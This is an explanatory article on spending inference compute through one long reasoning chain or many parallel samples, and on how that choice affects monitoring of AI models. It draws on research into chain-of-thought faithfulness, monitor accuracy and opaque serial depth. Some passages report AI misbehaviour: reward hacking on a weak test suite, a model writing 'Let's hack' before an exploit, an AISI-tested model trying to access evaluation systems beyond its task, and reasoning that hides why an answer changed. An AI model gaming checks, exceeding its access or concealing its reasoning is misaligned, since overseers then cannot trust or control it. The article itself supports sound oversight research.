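# Long reasoning chains or many parallel samples: what the choice means for overseeing AI models

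## What are the two ways of spending inference compute, and what can an overseer see of each?

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude use computation at two stages: training, which sets the model's internal numbers, and inference, when the finished model answers a prompt. The same model often answers better with more computation at inference. The two basic ways to use the extra computation are to have the model write one long piece of working before it answers, and to have it make many separate attempts, which some procedure then picks from or combines. The choice affects accuracy, speed and price, which people mostly compare, but it also affects how much working an overseer has to read and how many chances there are for a bad answer to pass a test.

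### Tokens, forward passes and written working

Models read and write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that an English token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 75 words. To produce a token, the model does one run of calculations through all its layers, called a forward pass, which uses the text so far to give every possible next token a probability. The system picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. Generating n tokens therefore takes n passes in a row, and *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) points out that the wait grows with length however much hardware is available. The system usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs.

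A chain of thought (CoT) is the working a model writes before its answer. Given 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then answer 408. The model takes each line as input when generating later text, so it can build on earlier steps. A model's no-CoT capability is what it can solve without writing any working.

Users first got chains of thought by prompting ordinary models to think out loud. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish these models from reasoning models, which developers train to write out extended working before they act or answer. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, uses "reasoning" to mean only that the model outputs an intermediate trace that works through the task step by step.

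A setting called reasoning effort lets users of current models adjust how much reasoning a model does. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", though each model supports only some of them, and its models may generate anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for a problem. The setting only influences the amount. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes effort as "soft guidance" and points developers who need a hard ceiling to a separate token limit.

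### One longer chain, or many separate ones

Serial scaling means spending more inference compute on one longer chain, in which each step can use the earlier ones. The usual way to do this is to raise the effort setting. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a cruder method. When the model is about to finish its reasoning, the software blocks the marker that would end it and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues.

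Self-revision is also serial. The model writes an answer, critiques it and rewrites it, perhaps for several rounds. Each step is a whole draft rather than a line of working, but the model can't start a new draft until it has finished the previous one.

Parallel sampling means drawing several answers to the same prompt independently, then combining them or choosing among them. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a competition problem whose correct answer is 210. Seven attempts give 204, five give 210, and the other four each give a different number. A majority vote returns the most common answer, 204, which is wrong.

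Best-of-n returns the one sample that a verifier scores highest. The verifier can be a test suite, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) or another language model. A good verifier would pick one of the five correct attempts, but a bad one might score a stray wrong answer higher. Coverage is the chance that at least one sample is correct, so it is the highest accuracy that any method of choosing among the samples can reach. This problem counts as covered because some attempts were correct, even though the vote chose a wrong answer.

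The two methods are easy to combine. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes a system for competitive programming that runs independent threads in parallel, each of which checks and refines its work over several rounds. Commercial products also combine the methods. The "Ultra" setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Raschka described in July 2026, runs four subagents at a high effort level. Buyers can't always tell which method they are paying for. For example, OpenAI also sells a "pro" mode that performs "more model work", which could describe either method.

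### The same 64,000 tokens, spent both ways

A model with a budget of 64,000 tokens could use all of it on a single chain or write 16 chains of 4,000 tokens each.

| | One chain of 64,000 | 16 chains of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| Passes that must run one after another | 64,000 | 4,000 |
| Elapsed time at 100 tokens a second | 10 min 40 s | 40 s |
| Look-backs to earlier tokens, leaving out the prompt | about 2.05 billion | about 128 million |
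| Text left behind | one text of about 48,000 words | 16 texts of about 3,000 words |
| Final answers | 1 | 16, before voting or selection |

The first two rows use a distinction from Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*. Total tokens measure the overall compute. Sequential tokens, the ones that have to come one after another, give the shortest possible wait. For a set of parallel chains the sequential count is the length of the longest chain, so one straggler holds up the whole batch. The 40 seconds also assumes enough hardware to run all 16 at once. (The speed of 100 tokens a second is only for illustration.)

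The look-backs come from attention, the part of the forward pass in which each new token draws on every earlier one. The 64,000th token, for example, draws on 63,999 others, and a chain of n tokens has about n²/2 look-backs in total. Splitting a fixed budget into N equal chains divides that total by N, which explains the 16-fold gap in the table.

This can greatly affect the total compute used. *Kinetics* (2025) counts memory traffic as well as arithmetic when measuring compute, and estimates that beyond 4,096 generated tokens attention uses 10 to 1,000 times as much as the rest of the model's work. Nearly all of the long chain's tokens fall in that range, while the short chains stop just before it.

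The gap is narrower when the prompt is long, because every generated token also looks back at the prompt, which adds the same number of look-backs to both allocations. With a prompt of 50,000 tokens, which is easy to reach when a model is working on a large body of code, the long chain needs only about 1.6 times as many look-backs as the 16 short ones. The gap also depends on the system's design. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), the model reasons in chunks and keeps only the current chunk in memory, so compute grows in proportion to the chain's length rather than its square.

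"Equal compute" is therefore ambiguous. If attention were the only computation, the compute used for the single long chain could produce 256 chains of 4,000 tokens, not 16. That would be about 768,000 words, 16 times as much text for someone to check. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) finds that most earlier comparisons count arithmetic operations, samples or tokens instead of money, and that few include the work of selecting or verifying answers in the same budget. Leaving out that work makes best-of-n look more efficient than it is, because a language model that scores all 16 chains by reading them in full has to process another 64,000 tokens.

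### What the overseer gets to read

A monitor is a person or model that reads a model's reasoning, actions or both to detect misbehaviour. The job increasingly falls to models: Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that it is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. (An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by running code.) In the 64,000-token example, the monitor might have any of the following in front of it:

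- **The single chain.** This is one record of about 48,000 words, false starts included, all of it written on the way to the answer that the user receives.
- **All 16 chains.** The amount of text is the same, but it comes in separate pieces. Under best-of-n, 15 of them led to answers that nobody will use. They still show what else the model was inclined to do with that prompt.
- **Only the winning chain.** At about 3,000 words this is far quicker to read. But the monitor can't tell whether the winner was typical or the one odd attempt in 16. After a majority vote there may be no single winner at all, since several chains can reach the same number by different routes.
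- **Only the answer.** Here the monitor may not even be able to tell which allocation produced it.

Self-revision raises a similar problem within the serial method. An overseer needs every draft and critique, not just the last draft, to see what changed between rounds.

It also matters which version of the text the monitor gets. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of access. The model's internal activations, the numbers passing through its layers, are closest to the computation. The raw chain of thought comes next, followed by a processed version such as a summary, and then the explanation that users read. Information can be lost at each step away from the model. A summary might leave out the hedging and backtracking that would have shown a reader how uncertain the reasoning was, or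 make a messy chain look more coherent than it is.

Customers of the big companies mostly can't see a model's raw reasoning. OpenAI doesn't release it through its developer interface, and provides a summary only to those who ask for one. Anthropic doesn't release it either. A separate model summarizes Claude's reasoning, and on the company's recent models even these summaries are off by default. Both companies still charge for the full reasoning, so a customer could pay for 64,000 tokens of it and read none. But OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that gpt-oss, a model people can run themselves, puts its raw chain of thought in a separate channel, where whoever runs it can read it.

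Developers can see much more of their own models than customers can. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with probes on the model's activations, then uses a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent, and ends with human reviewers. So "the overseer" could be a lab with access to nearly everything or a customer who sees only a one-paragraph summary. Dividing compute in a way that helps the lab oversee a model may not help the customer at all.

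### Seeing, believing and checking

Having the text is only a start. Several different things can still go wrong, and it's easy to run them together.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts actions, outputs and anything else an overseer can examine as evidence. Monitoring is easy when a model writes "Let's hack" in its working before it exploits a flaw in its reward function, an example from Korbak and colleagues. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. Li and colleagues describe a model that blamed a security flaw in some code on a mechanism that could not have caused it. A jury of three language models, which had the code, the full working and a reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis, but human reviewers rejected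 it.

Faithfulness is how accurately a chain of thought reflects the causes of the answer. Suppose a physics question comes with a note that a famous professor favours option C. The note leads the model to switch its answer from B to C, but its derivation of C never mentions the professor. A monitor can read the whole derivation and still not learn why the answer changed.

Legibility is how easily a reader can understand the chain. A chain that has shrunk to private abbreviations and odd symbols might be faithful, with every symbol used in the calculation, and still be useless to a human reader. Korbak and colleagues see a risk that training which rewards only correct final answers will push models toward such illegible chains.

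Exploitability is how easily an answer can get a good score from a flawed verifier without doing the job the score is supposed to measure. If a test suite tries a sorting program on just three lists, a program that stores those three sorted lists will pass. This is reward hacking, and it can be in plain view. Anyone who reads the code can see the stored lists, but the test suite checks only the program's output. Real cases can be more elaborate. AISI once set a model a cybersecurity task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

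A monitor can be judged by its recall, which is the share of misbehaving runs it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent runs it flags. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor flags 8 of them along with 20 of the 990 innocent runs. Its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is about 2%, but 20 of its 28 alarms are false. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide here, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

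In practice, recall is the harder of the two to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the misbehaviour. When AISI built a monitor for cheating in its evaluations, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated the misses by testing it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. It treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with a high false-alarm rate can be useful if it is easy to discard a suspicious action and sample another. With parallel sampling, overseers also have to decide whether a "run" means a single chain or the whole batch of 16.

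The question is which allocation makes a model's behaviour easier to see and harder to corrupt at equal compute. The effort of reading everything also matters, as does the number of problems each allocation solves, since nobody will adopt one that is easy to oversee but fails at the task. The allocation that makes behaviour easier to see may not be the one that makes it harder to corrupt. A long chain could give a monitor plenty to read but also give the model more room to find a flaw in a test that it can exploit. Sixteen short chains could be easy to read one at a time and still give a flawed verifier 16 chances to pick the wrong winner.

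## When does one long chain solve more than many samples, and when less?

An overseer can choose freely between one long chain and many samples only on problems that both can solve. Some problems require a chain of at least a certain length, and no practical number of shorter chains will solve them. On others, fresh samples do better than having the model revise its work. The published comparisons seem to contradict each other, mostly because researchers use "sequential" both for a model that reasons longer before it answers and for one that repeatedly revises a finished answer.

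### Finding a route through a graph

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest case for long chains, a mathematical one. Its test problem uses a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between some of them. The model gets a shuffled list of edges, a starting node s and two candidates, t1 and t2. Only one candidate can be reached from s, and the model has to identify it. The graph consists of two separate pieces with the same shape and random labels, so the only way to tell the candidates apart is to follow the links. The puzzle represents any reasoning in which each step starts from the result of the last.

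The paper's Theorem 1 compares two extremes as the number of nodes, n, grows. The first is a single chain whose length can grow as a fixed power of n. It solves every case, because a transformer (the design behind most current language models) that can write that much can run a standard search outward from s until it reaches t1 or t2. The second is a majority vote over chains whose length stays constant as n grows. Even if the number of chains grows as a fixed power of n, there are infinitely many graph sizes with at least one graph on which the vote does essentially no better than a coin flip.

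The proof treats the model as a circuit. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so a circuit of fixed depth can imitate it very closely. Theorists call the relevant class TC⁰: circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size, built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A constant number of passes in a row still has fixed depth, and taking a vote only adds one more majority gate. If the vote could solve the puzzle, then, so could a TC⁰ circuit. But connectivity is among the hardest problems in a class called L, the problems a computer can solve with very little memory, so TC⁰ would have to contain all of L. Complexity theorists widely believe that it doesn't, and the theorem assumes they are right. (The same limit on depth matters for how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down.)

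Theorem 1 covers only chains of constant length. For longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model of reasoning, in which an algorithm learns about the graph only by querying the neighbours of one node at a time. The number of queries stands in for the length of the chain. Suppose the graph is two separate paths of L nodes each, with s at the end of one of them. Then L − 1 queries are always enough to find the answer, but (L − 2)/2 or fewer leave the accuracy at exactly 50%, and a majority vote among such short chains does no better than chance. With so few queries, the algorithm always leaves some stretch unexamined on both paths, and the two paths could cross over there without contradicting any query result.

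### A small bridge graph

In the two-path case, the chains that fail are too short to reach the far end. A "bridge graph" is harder, because a chain can be long enough for the shortest route and still fail. In one prompt, Mirtaheri and colleagues asked language models whether node 0 is in the same piece as node 10 or node 27. Node 0 has two exits, and both lead to a junction at node 2. The route through node 1 takes two steps, and the route through node 8 takes seven. From node 2, the exit through node 9 reaches node 10 in two steps, and the exit through node 16 takes seven. For a chain that arrived through node 1, a third exit, through node 3, leads back to node 0 along the seven-step route. A junction's list of neighbours doesn't show which exit is short.

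Suppose a chain picks exits at random and has room for only four steps, the length of the shortest route. It reaches node 10 with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Otherwise it has to guess, so its accuracy is 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/2, or about 58%. That is only slightly better than guessing every time, but a vote among a few dozen chains would be right considerably more often than a single chain.

With ten of these loops in a row, and only the 20 steps that the shortest route requires, a chain's chance of finding the target falls to 1/2 × (1/3)⁹, or 1 in 39,366. A majority vote would need roughly 290 million such chains to be right two-thirds of the time. Best-of-n would need only about 16,000 for the same accuracy, because a verifier can check a complete path, but that number still triples with every extra loop. A single chain long enough to visit all 81 nodes in its piece is certain to find the target.

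The general result, Theorem 3, covers d loops, each with a short side of length l and a long side of length 2l, so the shortest route has length ld. For large d, a chain with slightly more than 2ld queries almost always succeeds. A chain about a quarter shorter, with slightly less than 1.5ld queries, has an advantage over guessing that shrinks exponentially as d grows, so a vote needs exponentially many such chains. The shorter chains usually fail because a chain has at least a 50% chance of taking the long side at each junction. It therefore averages at least 1.5l queries per loop, and a chain with fewer than that must take the short side more often than expected.

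Only Theorem 1 is about transformers. The two-path and bridge-graph theorems are about the query model, and the bridge-graph theorem uses a restricted version in which the search has to spread outward from s. Mirtaheri and colleagues say they have no proof that transformers follow the query model's rules, but their experiments are consistent with the idea. They trained small four-layer transformers on worked examples of the puzzle. A model trained on shortest routes found them about as often as a random walker would, which on the largest graphs was almost never. A model trained on full searches, including dead ends, solved them all.

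Three models with about 32 billion parameters each showed a similar pattern. They needed roughly 1,000 tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they spent many of those tokens describing their general approach. With fewer tokens than that, extra votes didn't help. With more, further length helped less and less, and adding samples became the more efficient way to improve. Even on a puzzle built to favour long chains, the best approach was to make each chain long enough and then sample several.

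### Redoing a finished answer

On ordinary benchmarks, by contrast, independent samples can do better than sequential reasoning. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models answer a question repeatedly, for up to eight rounds, with their earlier answers in view. They compared this with the same number of independent samples. On AIME 2025, which has 30 competition mathematics problems, a majority vote chose among the samples. On LiveCodeBench, a set of 167 programming problems, best-of-n chose the program that passed the most tests. The independent samples did better for models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families. On the mathematics problems, asking a model to find and fix problems in its previous answer worked less well than telling it "Please re-answer."

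One of three explanations Gu and colleagues tested is that parallel sampling does better only because it chooses among its answers at the end. They let the revision runs choose among their rounds in the same way, which narrowed the gap on programming but did not close it. With a perfect verifier choosing, the gap stayed as wide or grew, so the independent samples must have included a correct answer for more problems.

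Prompt length alone did not make the model worse at the programming tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 62.2% with the original prompts and 63.2% when they were padded with about 32,000 tokens of unrelated code.

The explanation that held up was that models explore less when they can see their earlier answers. They think less and repeat themselves more. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could see all its previous programs, its reasoning shrank to under 2,000 tokens on average. On an AIME problem whose correct answer was 735, Qwen3-14B answered 147 in two consecutive rounds, with the same bad shortcut and almost the same wording. The models' solutions were also more similar to each other in revision than in independent sampling, by two different measures.

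When Gu and colleagues showed the models their errors on the hidden tests as well as the public ones, revision caught up with parallel sampling for two of the three models. So revision seems to lag mainly because the models get no new information. Few real users could supply that feedback, though, since they would need the full test suite, which is already a very good verifier.

The comparison also matches the number of solutions rather than compute. The revision rounds were shorter, so the parallel side used more tokens, and some of its lead may come from that extra thinking.

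Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, found similar stagnation more widely. They ran three methods that build on earlier answers, using three models and three benchmarks. In 53.8% of runs, the method entered an "attractor", a set of answers that it then rarely left, within four rounds. An attractor is harmless if its answers are right, but at least 7.7% of the attractors were wrong on problems that the same model had solved in another run. Switching between two different models partway through got many of the runs out of their attractors and raised coverage 3.3 percentage points above that of a parallel baseline with matched compute. Building on earlier answers can therefore reach solutions that independent samples miss, but a single model tends to enter an attractor before it finds them.

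### Longer attempts or repeated ones?

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, report nearly the opposite of what Gu and colleagues found. They compared three, six or nine rounds of refinement with the same number of independent chains, using five open models and three benchmarks. Refinement won in 43 of 45 configurations, with one tie and one loss. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, where six rounds of refinement scored 76.7% and six independent chains scored 30.0%. Some of the other wins are tiny, and a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points.

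The conflict most likely comes from a token limit described in the appendix. Sharma and Chopra capped every round and every independent chain at 4,096 tokens. Their refinement prompt begins "Wait, continue your analysis" and supplies the reasoning so far. A model that ran out of room in the first round could therefore continue in the next, up to 24,576 tokens over six rounds, whereas each independent chain had to finish within 4,096 or fail. This makes their refinement partly just a longer chain. It would also explain why, with six rounds, Kimi-K2 gained 20 points from refinement on AIME 2025 but only about one on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions that probably need less working.

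Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also find evidence for long chains, on a task that needs no insight. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number, then named words from it and asked for a running total. Without writing out its working, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions in one go. R1, its reasoning counterpart, could do more than 100.

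Sinha and colleagues tested whether voting could replace a chain of thought by having a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, answer directly many times, using about as many tokens in total as its usual chain. Voting helped slightly but did much worse than the chain. They tested only one model this way, and the theorems don't explain the result, because a fixed-depth circuit can add up a list of numbers. Models could in principle learn to do these sums without a chain of thought, but mostly haven't. Sinha and colleagues also had models multiply a series of 2 × 2 matrices, which theorists think does require more depth. Without a chain of thought, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices.

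| Study | Serial side | Parallel side | Held equal | Better side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues, 32B models | One chain of up to 4,096 tokens | Vote over up to 64 chains | Nothing: they varied both | Serial, until the chain is long enough |
| Gu and colleagues | Up to 8 rounds of revision | Vote or best-of-n over full-length attempts | Number of solutions | Parallel |
| Sharma and Chopra | 3 to 9 rounds that continue the reasoning | Vote over chains of at most 4,096 tokens | Token limit | Serial |
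| Sinha and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B | Written working before each answer | Vote over answers with no working | Average tokens | Serial |

One long chain solves more than many samples when the samples are too short to finish the problem or contain no written reasoning. It solves less when every sample is a complete attempt and the long chain uses its extra compute to revisit an answer. How long an attempt should run and what to do after it finishes are separate decisions. Treating them separately resolves most of the conflict between results, though differences in models and tasks remain.

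Sinha and colleagues offer a hint about why a longer attempt behaves differently from a repeated one. When they planted wrong answers in the conversation history, ordinary models made more mistakes on later turns, even models with over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3's thinking models, which worked out each turn without referring to the earlier answers, did not. Self-revision removes that protection because it has the model work from its earlier answers.

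Whether longer chains are more accurate also depends on the model. Agarwal and colleagues compared the shorter and longer chains that models produced on the same hard problems. Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its longer chains and 22% of its shorter ones, while DeepSeek-R1 was right in 48% of its longer chains and 61% of its shorter ones. The researchers suspect the difference comes from how developers trained the two models.

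### More samples or a revision: results from October 2026

Those experiments mostly used models from 2025. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* is newer and introduces SELF-POT, a benchmark of 350 tasks in mathematics, programming and agent work. Five low-cost reasoning models first answered each task once, with up to 131,072 tokens for a mathematics or programming problem. That limit already allows a very long chain, so SELF-POT tests whether to then generate more attempts or revise the answer.

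For parallel sampling, it splits the final accuracy into two factors:

accuracy = coverage × conversion

Conversion is the share of covered problems for which the system submits a correct answer. For example, Qwen3-Next produced at least one correct answer in three samples on 38 of 60 mathematics problems, a coverage of 63%. The same model then acted as the judge and chose a correct answer on 30 of those 38, a conversion of 79%. Multiplying coverage by conversion gives the share of all problems solved, which was 50%. The model had solved 31 problems with a single attempt, so the judge's mistakes more than cancelled the gain from the extra samples.

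Revision needs a different formula, because it can spoil a right answer as well as fix a wrong one. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and d the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is (1 − p)r − pd, which is positive exactly when p is below r/(r + d). The more accurate the first answers are, the smaller d must be relative to r for revision to help. If revision repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, the threshold is 80%. A model that starts at 60% accuracy then gains 5 points, while one that starts at 90% loses 2.5.

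In SELF-POT, revision had almost no effect. Only two of the models had enough room in their context for a full critique. Across those two models' 320 mathematics and programming answers, revision corrected two wrong answers and spoiled two right ones. In one of the spoiled cases, the critique ran out of tokens, so the software discarded a correct program and submitted nothing.

More samples helped much more on programming when the selection worked. With two samples, and the public example tests used to choose between them, the five models gained 31 correct answers over a single attempt and lost none, an average improvement of 6.2 points. With three samples and the model itself as the judge, they gained 18 and lost 61, an average fall of 8.6 points. In 81 cases the system had a correct program but failed to submit one, usually because it never got a valid choice (64 cases) rather than because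 the model judged poorly.

A simple fallback rule was enough to reverse the loss. If the judge returns nothing usable, the system submits the first program that isn't empty. Applied to the same saved programs, this turned the 8.6-point loss into a 3.6-point gain with no new generation. Using the public tests instead of the judge did better still:

| Selection among the same three programs | Correct out of 500 |
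|---|---|
| Model judge | 376 |
| Model judge with the fallback rule | 437 |
| Public example tests | 453 |
| Most that any selection could reach | 457 |

The judge helped somewhat on mathematics problems, which have no public tests. Three samples and a judge beat a single attempt by 4.0 points on average. A majority vote over the same answers did nearly as well, with 182 correct against 186 for the judge with the fallback rule, and cost 12–21% less.

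These results don't show which method is better at equal compute, because SELF-POT only limits tokens and a method can stop well short of the limit. On mathematics with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, revision cost $0.096 a problem, while three samples and a judge cost $0.176. Each model also ran each method only once per task. The breakdown is still useful, because accuracy can drop after adding samples when software loses the answer, and the final score alone would make it seem that sampling doesn't work.

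### Where an overseer has a choice

An overseer who would rather read 16 chains of 4,000 tokens than one of 64,000 can make that swap only if the model can do the task in about 4,000 tokens. Each independent chain in Sharma and Chopra's experiment had almost exactly that limit, and Qwen3-235B scored just 36.7% on AIME 2025 with nine of them combined. For tasks like these, the overseer has to accept a longer chain or a much less capable system.

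Training can also favor longer chains. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a small model that found a valid route in 21% of graphs with three junctions and repeatedly retrained it on its own successful chains. After four rounds, it found a valid route in 92% of them, and its chains had grown longer, with backtracking that was absent from its original training examples. The training didn't reward length, but the model couldn't solve the puzzle with short chains, so rewarding success favored longer ones.

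Other tasks rule out ordinary parallel sampling, however short the reasoning is. If an agent has already sent an email or deleted a file, a second attempt can't start from the same place. This applies to 190 of the 350 tasks in SELF-POT, so on those the parallel methods compared several plans and carried out only one. That would suit an overseer, who could read the alternatives before anything irreversible happened, but it hasn't had a fair test yet. On everyday app tasks, two of the five models often failed to produce a usable plan or choice, and the average score fell by more than 4 points. Pausing every two steps for a self-review didn't help either. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 55 of 160 tasks with these pauses, down from 78 without them.

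The overseer has a real choice between one long chain and many samples on tasks where the budget covers one complete attempt, no step is irreversible, and there is a decent way to choose among answers. Many programming problems with example tests meet these conditions. On such problems, the developer can add samples without losing accuracy and can reasonably choose whichever approach is easier to oversee, as long as the verifier that picks the answer is hard to fool.

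## Must a model write down its serial reasoning?

Reading a model's chain of thought helps an overseer only if the reasoning that matters appears there. Ordinary language models have to write some of it down, because a transformer can do only a limited amount of serial computation before it produces a token. A long line of reasoning, in which each step needs the result of the last, must therefore pass through text. Korbak and colleagues summarize this as "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". How far an overseer can rely on this depends on how large the limit is, what counts as readable text, and whether developers keep building models this way.

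### Why long reasoning passes through text

In a model with 60 layers, layer 1 passes its results for each token to layer 2, and so on up to layer 60, whose output determines the next token. Attention also lets layers use results from earlier tokens, so when the model processes token 500, layer 30 can use what layer 29 computed for tokens 1 to 499.

Information can move up through the layers and forward through the text, but no connection carries it back down. Whatever layer 60 computed for token 499 can reach layer 1 for token 500 only through the token that the system picked. To continue beyond 60 layers, a computation has to return to the first layer as a written token.

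Suppose a calculation has 600 steps, each of which uses one layer and depends on the previous result. The model needs at least ten passes, so at least nine tokens must carry information from one pass to the next. If the steps don't depend on each other, the model can do many of them in a single pass without writing anything down. "Hard" here therefore means requiring a long sequence of dependent steps. A question that stumps most people because it requires obscure knowledge may take a model very few steps.

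### Counting the hidden steps

Layers are a crude unit, because one layer can do much more than another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use a measure from complexity theory called circuit depth. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations, called gates, connected by wires that never loop back. In their version, each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a fairly smooth function to a single number. Gates that don't need each other's results can run at the same time, so a circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output.

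Because each gate takes at most two numbers, long sums take several rounds. To add eight numbers, a circuit adds four pairs, then two pairs, then one. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through an example network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the products. The hidden neurons then apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

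| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (1 input per neuron) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (4 inputs per neuron) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (4 inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

Widening the layers adds little depth. With eight neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, each of the two sums would need one more round of addition, and the depth would rise from 9 to 11.

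Different circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a network is the smallest depth that any reasonably sized circuit for it can have:

depth of network f = min over circuits C that compute f (longest path in C)

"Reasonably sized" means the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters. Without this condition, a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would make a very deep computation look shallow. Finding the minimum depth for a real model is probably intractable, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound.

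The last step is to mark the points in the computation that a person can read, such as the prompt and each token the model writes. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points. If every token counts as readable, that path is never longer than one forward pass, however long the chain of thought is.

For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the calculation gives:

opaque serial depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

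T is the number of tokens in the context. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, log₂ T is 17 and the bound is 11,662. The logarithm comes from attention, which sums contributions from all T tokens, so doubling the context adds only 20 to the bound. Gemma 3 1B, with about a twenty-seventh as many parameters, has a bound of 4,490.

These numbers are upper limits on how much serial reasoning a model could do without writing it down. They don't show that Gemma performs 11,662 useful reasoning steps in a pass, since most of the gates do routine arithmetic, such as adding up the terms of a matrix multiplication.

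### Which steps count as readable?

If an overseer couldn't understand the tokens, the hidden path would run through all of them, so the choice of which points to mark matters more than the arithmetic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to choose, though neither gives a precise cut-off. One is to test whether someone who sees only the text can answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to look at what training optimized the text for. Models learn to write by imitating people, so their words start with human meanings, but they could lose those meanings under heavy training on getting the right answer.

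Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second approach into a stricter rule. A step in the computation counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned to produce this kind of output in pretraining, from material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Nobody has since added other kinds of output, such as raw vectors or invented symbols.
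- Nobody has modified the model to treat its tokens as a code for some different type of data.

Training also must not send corrections backward through the step as it does through internal layers. That would adjust the step to be as useful as possible to later layers, and nothing would keep it understandable to people.

The third condition closes a loophole in which a developer trains a translator to turn a model's activations into paragraphs of English and back, then runs the model through it repeatedly. Every intermediate step would look like text, but the translator's training would reward whichever paragraphs let it recover the activations, so the words could become an arbitrary code for them. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count the whole system as opaque.

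The rule is lenient in other ways. A chain of thought still counts as readable if ordinary reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this so that developers can calculate a design's depth before training it, when nobody can know how legible its reasoning will be. Requiring readable English might also push developers to train the text to look clean, which could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. A low score therefore means that long reasoning has to go through tokens, but people may not be able to follow them.

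For a standard transformer, their measure, called NLS depth, is roughly:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width of each layer, S is the context length, and the logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the width adds 240 to the depth and doubling the context adds 60, but doubling the number of layers doubles the depth.

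Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so their totals are smaller than those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. They count a depth of 1,922 for the 26 main blocks of Gemma 3 1B, less than half of the 4,490 above. Because the unit is flexible, they recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on their measure.

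For DiffusionGemma, the bound depends heavily on what counts as readable. The model starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block, instead of writing from left to right. Between revisions it passes along the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends likely tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the ordinary Gemma 4 model from which Google adapted it. If the blends are unreadable, a hidden path can run through all 48 revisions, and the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times the ordinary model's 21,235. If the blends are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's.

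Engels and colleagues tested which is closer to the truth by limiting each blend to a few tokens. The model did as well as before on mathematics, programming and science tests when each blend kept only the eight most likely tokens, or only those above 3% probability. The more probable tokens were mostly guesses at the final text, at the same position or nearby. Engels and colleagues conclude that this model is about as transparent as an ordinary one, but warn that a different design, or a lot of training on correct answers, could make the same channel much more opaque.

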